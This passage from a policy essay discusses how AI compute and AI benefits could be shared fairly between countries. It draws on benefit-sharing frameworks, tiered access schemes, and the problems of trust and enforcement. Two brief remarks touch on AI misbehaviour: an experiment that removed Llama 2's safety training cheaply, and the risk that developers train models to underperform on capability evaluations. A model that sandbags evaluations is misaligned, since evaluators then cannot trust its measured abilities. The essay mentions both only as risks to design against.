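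These results depend on the generous assumption that a unit of compute produces as many new skilled users in C as in A, although C may lack electricity and teachers. The model also assumes that nobody emigrates and that populations and the supply of compute stay constant. It is less generous in leaving out the training that skilled people give others. If each year's access added a tenth of the current stock instead of the starting stock, the gap would halve in 19 years. The model isn't a forecast, but it suggests that a floor alone does little to offset a head start. An allocator who wants C to catch up within a generation should pay for teachers and power lines as well as chips.

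### Three kinds of benefit to share

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published the most detailed comparison of what leading countries could share, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. In it, Dennis and colleagues found serious drawbacks in every option.

| Kind of benefit | Possible forms | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Pooled compute, training for engineers, open data | May help dangerous developers; each resource is worth little without the others; may slow progress at the frontier |
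| Use of finished systems | Subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, open models | Misuse; poor internet and electricity; buyers elsewhere can fake their location |
| Money | A share of profits, a global fund, more foreign aid | Companies' duties to shareholders; resistance from voters; disputes over who should receive it |

Sharing resources does the most for countries that want their own AI industry. States could pool compute, as European governments pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, and agree with the intended beneficiaries on how to choose users. But trained people can leave, and Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. They also note that taking chips from leading developers could delay discoveries that would have helped the recipients, which is the main argument for the capability rule.

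Subsidies would reach more people. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, so subsidies might become unnecessary for older models. Existing programmes are small. The US export bank, for example, approved nearly $8 million in financing from 2020 to September 2023 for developing countries to buy American AI.

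The best-known idea for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Another idea is for a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, so that payments rise with the industry's success.

Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares, whether resources should follow population and whether the poorest countries should get more, but they leave those questions for international talks. Their comparison still helps with combining principles, because it shows that an allocator can meet a claim with a different good. If C fails a security test for chips, it could receive money, internet cables or a narrow medical tool instead. That would respect its people's equal claim to benefit without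 giving its government anything dangerous, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to build its own models.

### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building capacity, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The first two serve equality, and the third follows a trust rule. The framework also covers what poorer countries need in place before they can benefit, which is the same concern with absorptive capacity that motivates the capability rule.

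Technology transfer and non-proliferation will sometimes conflict, and a list of pillars doesn't settle which should take priority. *Voice and Access in AI*, an earlier white paper (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), suggests reducing such conflicts by finding projects that serve both sides' interests, giving excluded countries a part in decisions, and assuring suppliers that recipients will use the technology safely. These measures would make conflicts rarer, but an allocator would still have to choose between the two goals with, say, a biology model that could help design both vaccines and pathogens.

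The practical proposals in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) would mostly give countries a minimum level of AI access and support. The paper recommends a public AI infrastructure modelled on UPI, India's public payments system, that would offer partner countries basic models, data in many languages, training for officials and compute credits from India's state supercomputers. It also proposes patent pools, which let many users license a set of inventions together, as health organisations have done with medicines. A separate review led by developing countries would document which uses of AI had helped or harmed them.

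None of these measures would give anyone a frontier model, which makes them easier for suppliers to accept. Even so, the declaration of India's February 2026 summit did not include the commitment to open-weight models that the initiative had requested.

### Tiers for systems and users

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a plan from the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, proposes three tiers, with different rules for different AI systems.

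| Tier | Typical users | Conditions of access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Students, teachers, the public | Almost none; anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
| Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses | Registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | Vetted organisations | Proof of identity, full records, access the operator can revoke | Not available for download |

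An evaluator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest score sets the tier:

T = max(capability, autonomy, stakes, use and safety)

A maths tutor built on a frontier model might score 1 on everything except capability, where it would score 3. It would then belong in the frontier tier, because a system's capability sets its minimum tier, however harmless its purpose. Above the frontier tier, Toh and Jain add a capability ceiling that no developer should exceed, whoever the users are.

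They oppose publishing frontier weights because developers test one version of a model and then cannot control the versions others make from it. They cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on compute to remove the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

The tiers sort systems and users without regard to nationality, so a vetted hospital in Lagos could get the same model as one in London. This is an advantage over the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The tiers also apply different principles at different levels, with near-equal access at the bottom and access based on trust at the top.

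But Toh and Jain's plan would take away some of the access that poorer countries have now. An open-weight model close to the frontier, such as Kimi K3, would probably fall in the top tier, so its developer could no longer publish the weights. Governments that now run such models freely would have to apply for access that someone else could revoke. The systems in the guaranteed tier would also be deliberately limited. If the evaluators never raised those limits, users in the learning tier would fall further behind each year, which would matter most in cybersecurity. Toh and Jain acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their weights anyway.

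The plan also doesn't provide anyone with money or chips, so the tiers would need a floor alongside them.

### Who would judge

Every combination except pure equality requires someone to measure merit, and the countries best able to measure it have a stake in the result. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to certify the tiers. National AI safety institutes would work inside their own countries, and an international body would set common standards. But a country without such an institute would depend on another country's. If British or American evaluators decided whether a Kenyan bank qualified for a frontier model, Kenyans could reasonably doubt their neutrality.

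Washington would oppose a world body. At a summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, objects to how Washington decides whom to trust. In a July speech, he urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI (Ma and Zhang, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026). The same day, he announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, so American officials are unlikely to accept it as a referee.

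*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that governments manage compute, data, algorithms and chips together to promote "equitable and controllable access", partly on the model of the World Trade Organization. Such an arrangement can be fragile. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

Giving the judges less to decide would help. Counting people is much easier than measuring skill, so a floor based on population limits the damage a biased judge can do. If a judge wrongly halves the number of skilled users in C, C's allocation falls from 190 units to 105 under the capability rule, a loss of 45 percent, but from 372 to 321 under the mixed rule, a loss of 14 percent. Judges could also confine themselves to facts that both sides can check, such as whether chips are where the owner says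 they are. They would still disagree about some things, including whether a police force's use of face recognition counts as misuse.

### What leading states would gain

A government that controls the best chips can sell access on its own terms, so it may see no reason to accept binding rules. In the example, the 40 percent floor would remove 180 of the 500 units A gets under the capability rule, and A would probably refuse if it owned most of the chips. A 5 percent floor would remove only 22 or 23 units, but in the growth model the gap in skills would then take about ten million years to halve. A floor small enough for the leader to accept easily may therefore barely reduce its head start, though it could still support basic services.

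Leading states have selfish reasons to share. Dennis and colleagues list new customers for their companies, help in enforcing export controls, support for their preferred safety rules, and less danger from cross-border attacks. But some models of competition suggest that if sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, a follower that would otherwise have stayed out of the race may join it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which considers what the US government could gain, therefore distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though it acknowledges that the line between them is unclear. Cheap chatbots and money are safer for the leader to give away than chips or training methods. Governments that want a say in the technology are asking for a share of power, which the leader has most reason to keep.

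Competition between the United States and China improves the chances of getting access. Xi has encouraged open-source AI, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he presented the new organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. But China has not committed to much either. According to IT之家's *总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026), the organisation will prioritise capacity building, leave members free to work with others, and place no unnecessary constraints on their AI development. These terms make it easy for both Pakistan and China to join.

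Excluded countries can also threaten to develop advanced AI without the leading nations. A memo presented by the Paris Peace Forum, an organisation that promotes international cooperation, argues that "bridge powers" acting together can still afford to train frontier models, though "the window is closing". It cites more than €20 billion in European computing projects. That is only a few percent of what America's biggest technology companies will spend on compute this year, so the threat isn't very strong. It may be enough to win better terms for Europe, but not for countries without such projects.

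A conditional promise would reduce the risk of being the first to share. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of American states that have pledged their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states do the same. The United States and China could each promise a minimum level of sharing that takes effect when the other's does. This would help if each is willing to share but fears being the only one, though it won't help with frontier chips if each would prefer that neither country share them.

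### Whether anyone would believe the promises

Under an exchange, a country may have to accept inspections or give up a project now in return for access later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that an actor commits itself when it makes backing out impossible or costly, and that the commitment is credible if others believe it will follow through. In the earlier example, the commitments cost the country 30 and access was worth 50. If it thinks the supplier will keep the promise with probability q, it should sign only if

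50q > 30

which means that q must be above 60 percent.

The record gives countries reason to doubt that it is. The nuclear powers haven't disarmed, and rich states removed the funding for the seabed authority's first mine before the mine existed. Dennis and colleagues add that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid.

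Developers also have a mixed record. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* (2026) sets out a plan for wider access, safety and shared gains. The company once had a legal cap on investors' returns, with anything above it going to a non-profit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit but doesn't require the company to give any profits away.

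One remedy is to divide the exchange into stages. Suppose there are ten, and in each the country gives up something worth 3 and receives access worth 5. If the supplier stops delivering at the fifth stage, the country loses 3 there but has already gained a net 8 from the first four. Staging works well for inspections and chip shipments, but badly for a country that must close its own frontier laboratory, because the engineers will leave long before the tenth stage.

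Another remedy is to make breaking the promise expensive. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) ask the G7 group of rich democracies for "enforceable guarantees for safe and durable access" to compute, data, models and platforms. Such guarantees are hard to enforce. A supplier could put money in an account abroad that recipients may draw on if it cuts them off without cause, or build the data centre in the recipient's territory, where the recipient could seize it. Either would be more convincing than a signed promise, but a government could still invoke national security and accept the loss.

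Companies may be easier to bind than states, because courts can enforce their contracts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms racing to build very powerful AI. The modelled firms benefited from joining a Windfall Clause in a wide range of scenarios, joined more often when the race was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning one another's capabilities. This is encouraging about incentives, but real firms would also have to believe that the clause will bind their rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that the ability to make credible commitments can create new risks. A supplier that can bind itself to share could use the same means to make a threat believable.

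### How countries and suppliers would game the rules

If compute depends on the number of skilled users, governments will inflate that number. Suppose C hands out 100,000 worthless certificates and the allocator accepts them. C's allocation rises from 372 units to 416 under the mixed rule, compared with a rise from 190 to 264 under the capability rule, so the floor reduces the gain from cheating by about two-fifths. A country also gains nothing under the mixed rule by splitting into several states, because the rule counts people and skilled users. Under equal shares per state, splitting A into ten would raise its total allocation from 250 units to about 769.

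A government can inflate its census, but outsiders can check the count against satellite images and phone records. Skill is harder to check. An allocator could give a practical test to a random sample of certificate holders, or make part of next year's compute depend on how the country used this year's. The second method would be unfair to newcomers unless they first received a trial allocation.

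Toh and Jain's rule of taking the highest score also resists some gaming. A developer gains nothing by calling its product educational if tests reveal dangerous abilities. But the developer can still train the model to do badly on those tests, so evaluators would need to examine the model itself as well as its answers.

Suppliers can cheat too. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could introduce new export controls on technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax them in return for concessions. The recipient would appear to benefit, but it would have made concessions only to regain access it had before. One safeguard is to fix a date and count as a benefit only access beyond what a country could buy on that date. If the United States had agreed to such a baseline on 1 November 2026, it could not present Brazil's exemption from the chip rule announced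 two weeks later as a benefit.
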